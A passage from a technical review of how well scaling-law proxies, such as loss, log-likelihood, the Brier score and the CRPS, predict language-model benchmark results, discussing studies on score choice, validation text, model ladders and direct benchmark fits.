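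| CRPS if the outcome is 120 | 10.0 | 36.8 |
| CRPS if the outcome is 1,000 | 890.0 | 564.8 |

When the outcome is 120, model B has a lower squared error than model A at every threshold between 80 and 120 (0.04 against 0.25). Between 120 and 1,000, model A has no error and model B's squared error is again 0.04. Over those 880 units, this small error adds 35.2 to model B's CRPS but nothing to its Brier score at 100.

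Merrill and colleagues found this pattern in the real forecasts. More capable models responded to growth by raising their values at the 90% level, while their values at the 10% level barely moved. But the four quantities often stop growing. In 91% of the games, for instance, the treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak. Whenever growth stopped, the values at the 90% level were far above the outcome. The correlation between capability and accuracy at that level fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest.

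The more capable models gave wider distributions, so this is not simply overconfidence. At the longest horizon, outcomes fell below the models' 90% level only 61% of the time on average, and more capable models tended to come closer to 90%. Their upper values were better calibrated but lay farther from the outcomes. Whether this makes their forecasts worse overall depends on how often rapid growth continues. In the example, model B has the better average CRPS if the outcome is 1,000 at least about 8% of the time and 120 otherwise.

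The choice of units also affects the comparison. If the CRPS used the logarithm of the quantity, the two models in the example would both score about 0.10 when the outcome is 120, while the Brier score would stay the same. Dividing each series by its typical size, as Merrill and colleagues did in some analyses, does not have this effect because it preserves the proportions within a series. Absolute error is the right measure if the harm from a bad forecast grows in proportion to the size of the error, which may be roughly true for hospital beds. For a general measure of "forecasting ability", using absolute units is a choice that helps determine the direction of the trend.

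The reversal holds across a wide range of Brier thresholds. Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,339 series of American measles cases from before the vaccine. For forecasts sixteen weeks ahead, the correlation with capability was −0.40 under the CRPS but positive under the Brier score at all nine thresholds they tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. The more capable models' worse CRPS must therefore come mostly from thresholds higher than nearly all the actual outcomes, where few people would think to set a yes-or-no question.

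The correlation of −0.42 has a 95% interval of −0.72 to −0.02, and leaving the treasury out of the four quantities shrinks the correlation at the longest horizon to −0.26, which could be chance. Similar reversals appeared in simulated epidemics, COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation, although the researchers chose the last three because growth was known to have broken off. There was no reversal for influenza, or for simulated series in which growth was linear before the fall. The finding applies to fast growth that may suddenly end, where it is strong enough to affect forecasts. A forecaster who plotted skill against the capability index would predict steady improvement from one score and steady decline from the other. The 2023 "mirage" paper had shown only that a score can make a smooth improvement look sudden.

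### Mathematical text: the same order under six scores

Other scores of the same outputs agree closely. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, took 1,363 equations from 138 recent physics and mathematics papers and hid the end of each one. Three models, at nine settings in total, read the preceding text and the start of the equation and wrote a guess at the rest. A separate scoring model then read the guess and assigned probabilities to the true ending, token by token. The result for each setting was a gain:

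gain = (average score per token with the guess) − (average score per token with a similar amount of earlier text from the paper)

A few tokens can dominate a score that uses the log-likelihood λ of each token directly. If a guess matches the true equation for several tokens, the scoring model becomes very confident that the next token will match too. If the true equation then has B + A where the guess had A + B, the true token might get a probability of 0.1% (λ = −6.9), even though the guess was mathematically correct. Ranard's main score therefore replaces any λ below −2 with −2, so all tokens with a probability under 13.5% count the same. The paper also reports results with floors of −3 and −5, and with two formulas that shrink large penalties gradually.

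The table shows the gains for four of the nine settings, with the small open model Qwen3-8B as the scoring model.

| Score per token | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | Claude Opus 4.7, medium reasoning | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.4 nano, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, unchanged | +0.134 | +0.106 | +0.073 | −0.048 |
| λ with a floor of −5 | +0.236 | +0.211 | +0.181 | +0.079 |
| λ with a floor of −3 | +0.227 | +0.207 | +0.183 | +0.106 |
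| λ with a floor of −2 | +0.201 | +0.184 | +0.166 | +0.108 |
| −√(−λ) | +0.196 | +0.178 | +0.158 | +0.093 |
| −log(1 − λ) | +0.129 | +0.116 | +0.102 | +0.054 |

The values sometimes differ by more than a factor of two, but all six scores rank the nine settings in the same order. The order stays the same when Kimi K2.6, a far larger model from another company, does the scoring.

Scores that rank the models in the same order can still lead to different forecasts. GPT-5.4 nano beats the earlier text from the paper under every softened score in the table but loses to it under the plain log-likelihood. If the threshold were "better than the earlier text", the choice of score would determine whether this model had reached it. The choice of score also affects the measured rate of improvement. GPT-5.5 used about ten times as many reasoning tokens at high reasoning as at low reasoning, which increased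 its gain by about 15% under the plain log-likelihood and by about 5% with a floor of −2.

On individual equations, the choice of score can even change the ranking. Ranard tested the scores on the toy equation Z = X + A + B. A guess with a wrong symbol, X + Y, led to an average log-likelihood of −3.24 per token, while a sentence that only announced some equations about sums led to −1.95. When each token's log-likelihood was floored at −2, the wrong guess scored higher, at −0.90 against −1.10. The scores agree over the whole benchmark because the stronger models' advantage over weak ones is broad. For GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4 nano, the whole distribution of gains is shifted upwards, so it hardly matters how much weight a score gives the worst tokens.

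### When scores agree

There is an exact condition for when proper scores agree on probabilities of yes-or-no events. A score is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that the Brier score, the logarithmic score (the log-likelihood of what happened) and the CRPS are all proper.

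People might take a precaution whenever the forecast probability of an event exceeds some level, such as 5% or 50%. For each level, one can calculate how much they would lose by relying on a given forecaster. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes how every proper score is a weighted average of these losses over all levels. The Brier score weights all levels equally. The logarithmic score weights each level θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the 1% level counts about 25 times as much as the 50% level.

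So a forecaster who is better at every level does better on every proper score. If one forecaster is better at some levels and another at others, which one scores better depends on how the score weights those levels. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares two systems that forecast solar flares. The first was better at levels up to about 30%, and the second at levels above 50%. The second had the better Brier score, but the first had the better logarithmic score, because the second had given a probability of zero to an event that then happened, and the logarithmic penalty for that is infinite.

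The ranking of forecasters of similar quality often depends on the score. *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* (Merkle and Steyvers, 2013) notes that researchers often find the choice of score matters little, but usually after trying only a few popular ones. In that paper's data on forecasts of world events, the rank correlation between the Brier and logarithmic rankings was only 0.15, according to *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026). *ScoringBench* also compared models that predict numbers from tables of data, on 101 datasets, and again the ranking depended on the score. The differences between the leading models were tiny, though, so their order could easily change.

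The same reasoning explains the results for language models. In the Freeciv and measles forecasts, more capable models did better at ordinary values of the outcome and worse at extreme ones, so whether performance appeared to improve or worsen with capability depended on how much weight the score gave to extreme values. In the equation experiment, the stronger models did better across almost the whole range. The theorem does not strictly cover scores with a floor, but the logic is similar. Before extrapolating, a forecaster can compare small and large models at each level of the outcome. If the larger models are better at every level, switching to a different proper score may change the measured pace of progress but not its direction.

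The multiple-choice scores also disagree because the log-likelihood leaves out the wrong options. The Brier score is not inherently erratic. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), for example, compared cross-entropy loss with a Brier-type score that covered every possible continuation of one to four tokens, rather than a list of options. Across several language models and their training checkpoints, the rank correlation was −0.991 (negative because lower loss is better).

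Totals can agree this closely even when their components behave differently. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) splits cross-entropy loss into three parts, only one of which fell steadily as models grew. Another tended to get worse, and the third had no consistent trend. A score that weighted these parts differently could follow quite a different trend.

Another weakness of the choice-normalised probability as a proxy is that its average over questions is not a proper score. If a model's preferred option is right on 60% of two-option questions, and the model gives that option a probability of 0.6 each time, the correct answer receives 0.52 on average. If a later version gives the same options a probability of 1, the average rises to 0.60, although the preferred option is right no more often. The Brier score worsens from 0.48 to 0.80, but a forecaster who extrapolated the average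 probability would count the change as progress.

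## Predicting task results from loss on general text

Researchers most often extrapolate a model's loss on general text, such as web pages. Developers already measure this loss during training, and the same number can be used for every task. But the text isn't tied to any particular task, so forecasters also need a curve that relates loss to task results. Two papers from March 2024 argued for such curves, using the small models and the benchmarks of the time.

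### An average over 17 tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three public collections of text, called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. When they plotted the models' average error rate on a set of tasks against their loss on C4, the points lay close to a curve of the form

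error = ε − k × exp(−γ × loss)

where ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and γ are constants estimated from the data. In terms of perplexity, this is ε − k × perplexity^(−γ). The "mirage" paper's rule for exact match, in which the chance of success is p^L, is the special case with ε = k = 1 and γ equal to the length of the answer. That rule uses the perplexity of the answer itself. Perplexity on web pages has no such direct link to the answers, which is why the constants have to be fitted.

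For models trained on RedPajama, the fitted equation was error rate = 0.857 − 2.21 × exp(−0.715 × loss). As the loss falls from 3.5 to 3.0 to 2.5, the predicted error rate falls from 68% to 60% to 49%, so equal reductions in loss lead to increasingly large reductions in error.

The main test used a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. The researchers forecast its error rate in two stages, with loss as the proxy, using smaller models that together took a twentieth of its compute. The table shows the gap between the predicted and measured error rates as a percentage of the measured rate.

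| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

Averaging across tasks helps partly because overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. It also smooths out jumps on individual tasks. In Zhao's model of learning, abrupt gains in separate skills similarly combine into a smooth average loss.

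If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and each about 15%, their average would typically be off by 15 ÷ √17, or about 4%. Errors cancelling out across tasks therefore doesn't fully explain the 0.05% error for RedPajama, and the best results were probably lucky. The 2.94% error for RefinedWeb and the 3.6% error for a smaller model trained on 900 billion tokens are better guides. The forecast was also fragile, since removing one 1.4-billion-parameter model from the fit between loss and error rate raised the RedPajama error from 0.05% to 10.64%.

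Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 percentage points above chance. This is a sensible way to avoid fitting noise, but it removes the tasks on which small models show no ability, and forecasters most need a proxy for those tasks. Averaging all 46 tasks still gave an error below 3%, but tasks on which every model guesses make the average easier to predict because they add a constant to it.

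### A threshold in the loss

The other paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), looked at tasks one at a time. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. At any given loss, the three models performed about equally well, even though the smaller ones had needed far more training tokens to get there. Loss therefore indicated a model's progress better than its size did.

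On eight of the benchmarks, results improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, which consists of exam questions, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The 28 smaller models trained in the same study all stayed close to chance on these four. Someone with only those 28 models could have forecast a larger model's loss very well without knowing that results on these benchmarks would begin to improve at about 2.2.

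Du and colleagues then checked whether the jump came from scoring answers as right or wrong. They re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability stayed at chance level until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for spreading probability evenly over the four options. If correct answers are spread evenly across the options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, even though it is right as often as random guessing. A forecaster who extrapolated the early improvement would therefore have been tracking a decline in overconfidence rather than a gain in knowledge.

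This weakens the argument that smooth scores make jumps disappear, at least for scores that compare the right option with the wrong ones. Du and colleagues reject the log-likelihood of the correct answer as a measure of ability because it ignores the wrong options. The threshold is also of limited use for comparing models. Loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer divides it, so a loss of 2.2 may not mean the same thing for another developer's model.

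### Eighteen tasks out of 46

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined the published results for all 46 tasks. They looked for tasks whose results form a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. They found 18 (39%) and sorted the other 28 into five groups.

| Pattern | What happens on the task as loss falls |
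|---|---|
| Predictable | Results improve along a line, after the transformation |
| Inverse | Results get worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Results change direction |
| Noisy | Results improve, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | Results show no clear relation to loss |
| Breakthrough | Results stay flat and then rise steeply, in an S-shape |

This is consistent with the accurate forecasts of the average. Gadre and colleagues had reported that predictions for single tasks were much worse and left them to future work. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was one of the 17 tasks in the predictable average, but its own trend was nonmonotonic. A forecast of the average can be accurate but of very little use for predicting any one task in it, which is a serious limitation when the aim is to forecast a single dangerous skill.

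### The choice of validation text

A model's loss also depends on the text used to measure it. A developer who changes the training data cannot compare the new model's training loss with the old one's, because they are averages over different text. Comparing the models requires choosing a validation text and scoring both on it.

Lourie and colleagues showed how much can depend on this choice. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of English web pages with very little code, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. They measured each model's loss on two validation texts, C4 itself and a collection of code in 100 programming languages, and plotted results on HellaSwag and CoQA against each loss. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description. In CoQA, it answers a conversational series of questions about a passage.

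| Task | Plotted against loss on C4 | Plotted against loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both training sets give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Within each row, the models and their task results stay the same, and only their horizontal positions change. A made-up example shows how a reversal can happen.

| Model | Training data | Loss on web pages | Loss on code | Task accuracy |
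|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Web pages | 3.0 | 2.5 | 30% |
| B (small) | Web pages and code | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10% |
| C (larger) | Web pages and code | 3.0 | 1.5 | 35% |

Models A and C have the same loss on web pages, but C is more accurate on the task, which makes the mixed data look better. Comparing models with the same loss on code makes the web pages look better instead, because A is far more accurate than B. Part of B's training was on code, which lowered its loss on code without helping much with the task.

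The choice of text used to measure loss can distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster has studied only models trained on web pages, and their accuracy rises by 20 points for each one-unit drop in their loss on code. The forecaster would then predict an accuracy of 50% for Model C from its loss on code, but 30% from its loss on web pages. Its actual accuracy is 35%. Both losses are smooth and might fit the earlier models' accuracy very well.

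The problem is much smaller if the training data stay the same. Gadre and colleagues found that their formula described the models whichever of the three collections supplied the validation text, but they had to fit it separately for each training set. Developers often change their data between model generations, so a forecaster can't assume the data will stay the same. It is also unclear which text to use. Loss on code might be a good choice if the target is programming, and some companies now track loss on their own code, but the text that looks most relevant may not give the best forecast.

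One alternative is to use many texts. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) models accuracy as a function of the losses on more than 200 validation sets and closely fits results on 14 benchmarks. This avoids relying on one text, but the formula has many constants to estimate.

### Same task, different trend

Even with the same validation text, two research groups can see different trends on the same task. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' models with 200 checkpoints from DataDecide, a public collection of small models, and measured every model's loss on C4. The two projects had ten tasks in common, and three of them showed clear differences:

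- On MMLU, results improved as loss fell in both projects, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed greatly.
- On CommonsenseQA, results changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' models and followed a clean curve in DataDecide.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Gadre and colleagues' models showed a trend and the DataDecide models did not.

The CommonsenseQA versions had different numbers of answer options, which changes the score for guessing. The projects also used different architectures, prompts and numbers of worked examples, and sometimes one project asked the model to choose an option while the other scored the text of the answer. With so many differences, it is hard to know which ones mattered for a given task. Lourie and colleagues excluded another test from their analysis because its answer key was wrong.

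The DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend on BoolQ to be visible. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points for each unit drop in loss, with random variation of about 3 points between models. If the models' losses are spread evenly over a range of 0.2, the trend accounts for a difference of only 2 points between the best and worst models, and the correlation between loss and accuracy is about -0.19. If the same relation holds over a range of 1.5, the correlation is about -0.82. A task that seems to show no trend may therefore show one across a wider range of losses, so a forecaster should check the range before rejecting a proxy.

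### How much the 39% figure proves

The 39% figure depends on how the researchers sorted the tasks. Their paper illustrates the six patterns with examples but sets no numerical cutoff, so another reader might group some tasks differently. Some of the scatter may also come from the tests themselves. Two of the 46 have only 32 questions, and on a test that size, the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The 46 tasks are also not a random sample of what people want to forecast. I would not treat 39% as an estimate of how often prediction works in general, though the examples of reversals don't depend on that figure.

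The models were also small by current standards. Most scored close to chance on hard tests such as MMLU, and tasks that showed no trend might have shown a breakthrough or a smooth trend with larger models. This only partly defends loss as a proxy, because forecasters always have to work from models smaller than the one they are forecasting.

Small models are also harder to train well. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which shares its first author with the 2025 re-analysis, varied how many training configurations, such as different learning rates, the researchers tried at each model size. With 4 configurations per size, no scaling law for the loss was visible. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it extrapolated accurately only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of configuration. The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss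 rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

Poor tuning could explain why many forecasts of the loss go wrong, but it is a weaker explanation for the irregular curves relating loss to task results. *Small-Scale Experiments* assumes that, for a fixed training set, models with equal loss have equal abilities. If so, a badly tuned model has a higher loss and correspondingly worse results, which keeps it on the same curve as well-tuned models.

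The most important objection is that a curve can be irregular and still be predictable. For example, a forecaster who has models on both sides of the bend in an S-shaped breakthrough may be able to extend the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a small neural network on thousands of accuracy curves from public training runs. The team again includes all three people who wrote the re-analysis. For a new run, the network received the accuracies from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities that the model being trained gave to 256,000 pieces of text, and predicted the accuracies for the rest of the run.

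Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that predict accuracy from loss, even though the researchers gave the curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss. The network also did better on models larger than any in its training data, and on one with a different architecture.

This is good evidence that a task can be predictable even when a simple curve fails to predict it, but it is less clear that the curve's simple shape was the main problem. The network used the run's earlier accuracies on the task, while the curves used only its loss. In a comparison of versions of the network, one that used past accuracies and no information about loss achieved about 90% of the improvement. Adding the average loss gave no further benefit. Adding the probabilities of individual pieces of text accounted for the remaining 10%,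 which suggests that averaging them into a single loss discards useful information.

The result gives some support to predicting task results, but little to using average loss as the proxy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits accuracy directly to compute, and its results suggest the same. Past accuracies are least informative when they are all at chance. The 66 tasks were multiple-choice or similar tests on which small models often make some progress, and Hu and colleagues note that tasks with written answers may behave differently.

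### Converting one loss into another

If a forecast depends on the validation text, it would help to know how losses on different texts are related. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, ranging from web pages to pure code. They found that one formula could convert between losses:

target loss = K × (source loss − E₀)^κ + E₁

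E₀ and E₁ are the floors of the two losses, and K and κ are constants fitted for each pair. The formula can relate a model's loss on its training data to its loss on other text, or relate the losses of two models trained on different data with the same number of parameters and tokens. The predictions remained accurate for models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest models used in the fit.

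The exponent κ determines whether equal improvements in the source loss bring growing or shrinking improvements in the target loss. Suppose K = 1 and the source loss above its floor falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. If κ = 2, the target loss falls by 0.56 in the first step and by only 0.24 in the second. If κ = 0.5, it falls by 0.24 and then by 0.39. In models trained mostly on English, the researchers found that further progress on English brought less and less progress on code. For the answers to benchmark questions, they often found growing improvements instead. A straight-line extrapolation would be too optimistic when improvements shrink and too pessimistic when they grow.

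Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, then tested what changes these curves by varying one feature of training at a time across more than 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or tokenizer usually had a small effect, and changing model size, context length or optimizer settings had little or no effect. There were exceptions, including one group of public models that did not fit the curve, and the researchers could only guess why. Still, the pattern explains much of the disagreement over loss as a proxy. Du and colleagues found that equal loss meant equal performance because all their models were trained on the same data, and the reversals on CoQA appeared when the data differed.

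When the training data change, forecasters can train a few small models on the new data and use them to convert the existing scaling law. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that with as few as eight models on a new dataset, this could give substantially better predictions than fitting a new law from scratch.

For benchmark questions, however, both papers predict the loss on the correct answer, and accuracy must still be predicted from that loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found one model that never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, although its loss on the correct answers followed the formula as well as on other tasks. Loss can therefore be predictable while accuracy is still at chance, but it doesn't show when accuracy will start to rise.

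### When lower loss goes with worse results

Predicting task results from loss is harder in chemistry, where the loss can keep improving while the results get worse. Chemical language models learn to fill in missing symbols in molecules written as strings. Researchers then adapt them to predict properties such as toxicity. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) tested such models on 36 properties, varying model size, amount of data and length of training separately.

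Loss fell in all three experiments, but results on the properties depended on whether model size, the amount of data or training length was varied. Larger models tended to do better. More data helped up to about 2.7 billion tokens, then helped little or made results worse. Longer training helped least. When the model was kept fixed and only a linear predictor was trained on top of it, performance peaked before the model had read the whole dataset once. For 26 of the 36 properties, checkpoints with lower loss tended to give worse predictions.

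A better choice of validation text would not have solved this. Sagawa and Kojima also measured the loss on the molecules from the property tests, and it fell just as steadily. The models got better at filling in symbols for those molecules, while their internal representations became less useful for predicting the molecules' properties. Two more elaborate measures, one based on the curvature of the loss and one on the direction of training updates, were also unreliable.

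The experiment on longer training was extreme, though. Its 4.87-million-parameter model read 42.4 billion tokens four times, or about 35,000 tokens per parameter, while Gadre and colleagues never went above 640. The chemistry models also differ from chatbots in their training objective and in how researchers adapt them to tasks. The chemistry results are therefore weak evidence about how the next large language model will perform. Loss worked best in the experiment with larger models, which was the closest to ordinary scaling.

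## Tests of task-specific proxies against larger or later models

Forecasters can extrapolate a proxy tied to the task, such as the log-likelihood of the correct answer, instead of loss on general text. They can compute this log-likelihood even for a model that never writes a correct answer. The best way to check such a proxy is to backtest its forecasts on larger models or later checkpoints.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* describes one of the best-known forecasts of this kind. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's mean log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by fitting a power law to models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The mean log pass rate is the logarithm of the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, averaged over problems. OpenAI noted that results on individual problems could get worse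 with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

The mean log pass rate gives hard problems far more weight than an ordinary average does. For a model with pass rates of 90% and 0.1% on two problems, raising the second rate to 1% adds less than half a percentage point to the average pass rate but 1.15 to the mean log pass rate. Raising the first to 100% adds 5 points to the average but only 0.05 to the mean log pass rate. Accurately forecasting the mean log pass rate is therefore not enough to forecast how many problems the model will solve. The metric also requires problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

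In 2024, Meta's researchers forecast Llama 3's accuracy on multiple-choice tests in two stages. They first related training compute to the normalised negative log-likelihood of the correct option, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that number into accuracy.

### The model ladder

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, made the two-stage approach systematic. They tested it on a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The "ladder" is a set of small models of increasing size, trained on varying amounts of data. Training the whole ladder took about 1% as much compute as training the target models. The forecast has four steps:

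1. For each small model, measure the average loss L on the correct answers to the task's questions.
2. Fit L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, accuracy = b + a/(1 + exp(k(L − L₀))). As the loss falls, accuracy rises from b towards b + a.
4. Put the target model's N and D into the first formula, and the resulting loss into the second.

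The first formula treats parameters and data separately because two models with the same compute can split it very differently between the two. The smaller target model was trained on about 570 tokens per parameter, while a common rule for minimizing loss with a given amount of compute is about 20.

On four of the eight multiple-choice tasks, the predicted accuracy was within about 2 percentage points of the measured accuracy. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Tasks whose scores fluctuated more between checkpoints tended to have larger errors. The effect of these errors on a forecast depends on how fast accuracy rises with compute. If accuracy rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a 2-point error changes the predicted compute needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of 1.6, and a 6.9-point error changes it by a factor of about 5.

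The method needs a list of answer options, since the target is accuracy at picking the most likely option. For programming problems, where many different programs are correct, it is less clear which proxy would replace the loss on the correct option.

### How errors accumulate over two stages

The second curve can shrink or enlarge an error in the predicted loss, and it also has errors of its own. In the following example, the true relation is accuracy = 25% + 75%/(1 + exp(8(L − 0.8))), and the target model's loss, L, is 0.70.

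| Predicted loss | Fitted steepness k | Predicted accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (correct) | 8 (correct) | 76.7% | 0 |
| 0.67 | 8 | 80.4% | +3.7 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 78.3% | +1.6 |
| 0.67 | 9 | 82.2% | +5.5 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 78.5% | +1.7 |

When both stages are too optimistic, the combined error is slightly larger than the sum of the two stages' errors. In the last row the errors partly cancel, so a small final error in a backtest does not prove that either stage was right. A forecaster can check for this by comparing predicted and measured loss as well as predicted and measured accuracy.

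The slope of the second curve determines how much a first-stage error matters. Around a loss of 0.70, a 0.01 change in loss changes accuracy by about 1.3 points. At a loss of 1.5, where the model is barely above chance, the same change moves accuracy by only about 0.02 points. The small models used for fitting may all lie on this flat part, in which case the data hardly determine how steeply the curve rises in the region the forecast depends on.

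### Fitting the benchmark score directly

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple leave out the intermediate score. Their formula for a benchmark is

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for that benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first replace Q with (Q − chance)/(1 − chance), so that guessing scores zero. To find the level of chance, they averaged the results of ten very small models.

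If accuracy on a test with four options is 40% and α is 0.2, the formula predicts 52% with 10 times the compute, 65% with 100 times and 75% with 1,000 times. Accuracy rises in an S-shape, with gains that start small, grow, and shrink again near 100%.

The researchers did 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For the main backtest, they used models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the results of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the error averaged 2.0 points, and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of school science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. A more flexible curve, a power law with one bend, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each curve was more accurate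 on six of the benchmarks.

The direct fits also beat two-stage forecasts that used the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer as the proxy:

| Method | Average error on larger models, in points | Average R² on the models used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, formula above | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Direct, power law with one bend | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, straight line from proxy to accuracy | 4.4 | 0.943 |
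| Two-stage, S-shaped curve from proxy to accuracy | 4.7 | 0.974 |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors accumulating over the two stages. The two-stage curves sometimes fitted the smaller models more closely, as on ARC Challenge, but on average the direct fits were closer for those models too. The paper does not separate the errors of the first stage from those of the second, so accumulation is plausible but not established. The number of constants is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the power law with a bend has six and still did better than either two-stage method.

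The paper describes the figures as averages over all benchmarks, but those for the two direct methods match the averages for five multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The test also covered less than a tenfold increase in compute, whereas the model ladder had to predict the performance of models far larger than any in the ladder. The direct method's smaller error over this short range does not show that it would have been more accurate over the longer one.

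A direct forecast also depends on a choice of scale. The formula gives a straight line when the logarithm of −ln Q is plotted against the logarithm of compute. With A = 10 and α = 0.2, it is exactly the curve in the earlier worked example, where success was exp(−10 × loss) and the loss followed a power law with no floor. Forecasting directly therefore only removes the need to measure the loss. The formula still assumes a particular shape for progress and, unless the forecaster adds a ceiling, an eventual accuracy of 100%.

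The bigger limitation is that direct forecasts need a trend that is already visible in the target. Krajewski and colleagues excluded models that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit because their results were too noisy. Models trained on C4 instead of the mixture with code and mathematics stayed at chance on the code and mathematics tests, so there was no trend to fit.

The researchers extended their forecasts to models with different ratios of data to parameters by replacing the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β. The average error on held-out models was 1.8 points. For programming problems, they also modelled the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Extra attempts lowered the negative log of this chance more in models with more training compute, so the measured benefit of compute depends on how many attempts the score allows.

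### Does the intermediate score matter?

An appendix to the same paper compares intermediate scores by fitting an S-shaped curve that relates each one to accuracy. The table gives the typical distance, in percentage points, between each curve and the measured accuracies.

| Intermediate score | ARC-Easy | ARC Challenge | SciQ | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
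| Answer log-likelihood | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Loss on C4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

All the fits are close, and the paper concludes that developers can choose a proxy for convenience. That may be true for describing models that share a training recipe and data, because all their scores improve with compute and any one can replace the others. The evidence that it is true for forecasting is weaker, because the table shows only how well the curves fit existing models, and the backtest of two-stage forecasts used only the log-likelihood.

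The first stage could also differ between proxies. Krajewski and colleagues assume it doesn't, citing work by Brandfonbrener and colleagues on converting one loss into another, but the Brier score is not a loss of that kind. It follows accuracy closely because it takes the wrong options into account, and the earlier re-scoring experiments showed that these options make the score harder to predict from compute. Switching from log-likelihood to the Brier score may therefore make the second stage easier and the first stage harder. Only a backtest of the full forecast can show which effect is larger.

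Some parts of a benchmark can predict the overall score much better than others. The researchers tried to predict a model's overall accuracy on MMLU from its accuracy on each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Sociology accounted for 99% of the variation in overall accuracy, college chemistry for 40%, global facts for 24% and professional law for none. Some subjects have few questions, and some were probably too hard for these models, so the subject that seems closest to the target may still predict it poorly.

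### Eighty proxies from expert solutions

Patel and colleagues looked for proxies that work on harder tasks. They gave a model an expert's written solution and recorded the probabilities it assigned at each token, rather than having it solve the problem. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the correct next step when given the steps before it. One pass through the text is enough to compute every proxy, so the method takes much less compute than having the model write full answers.

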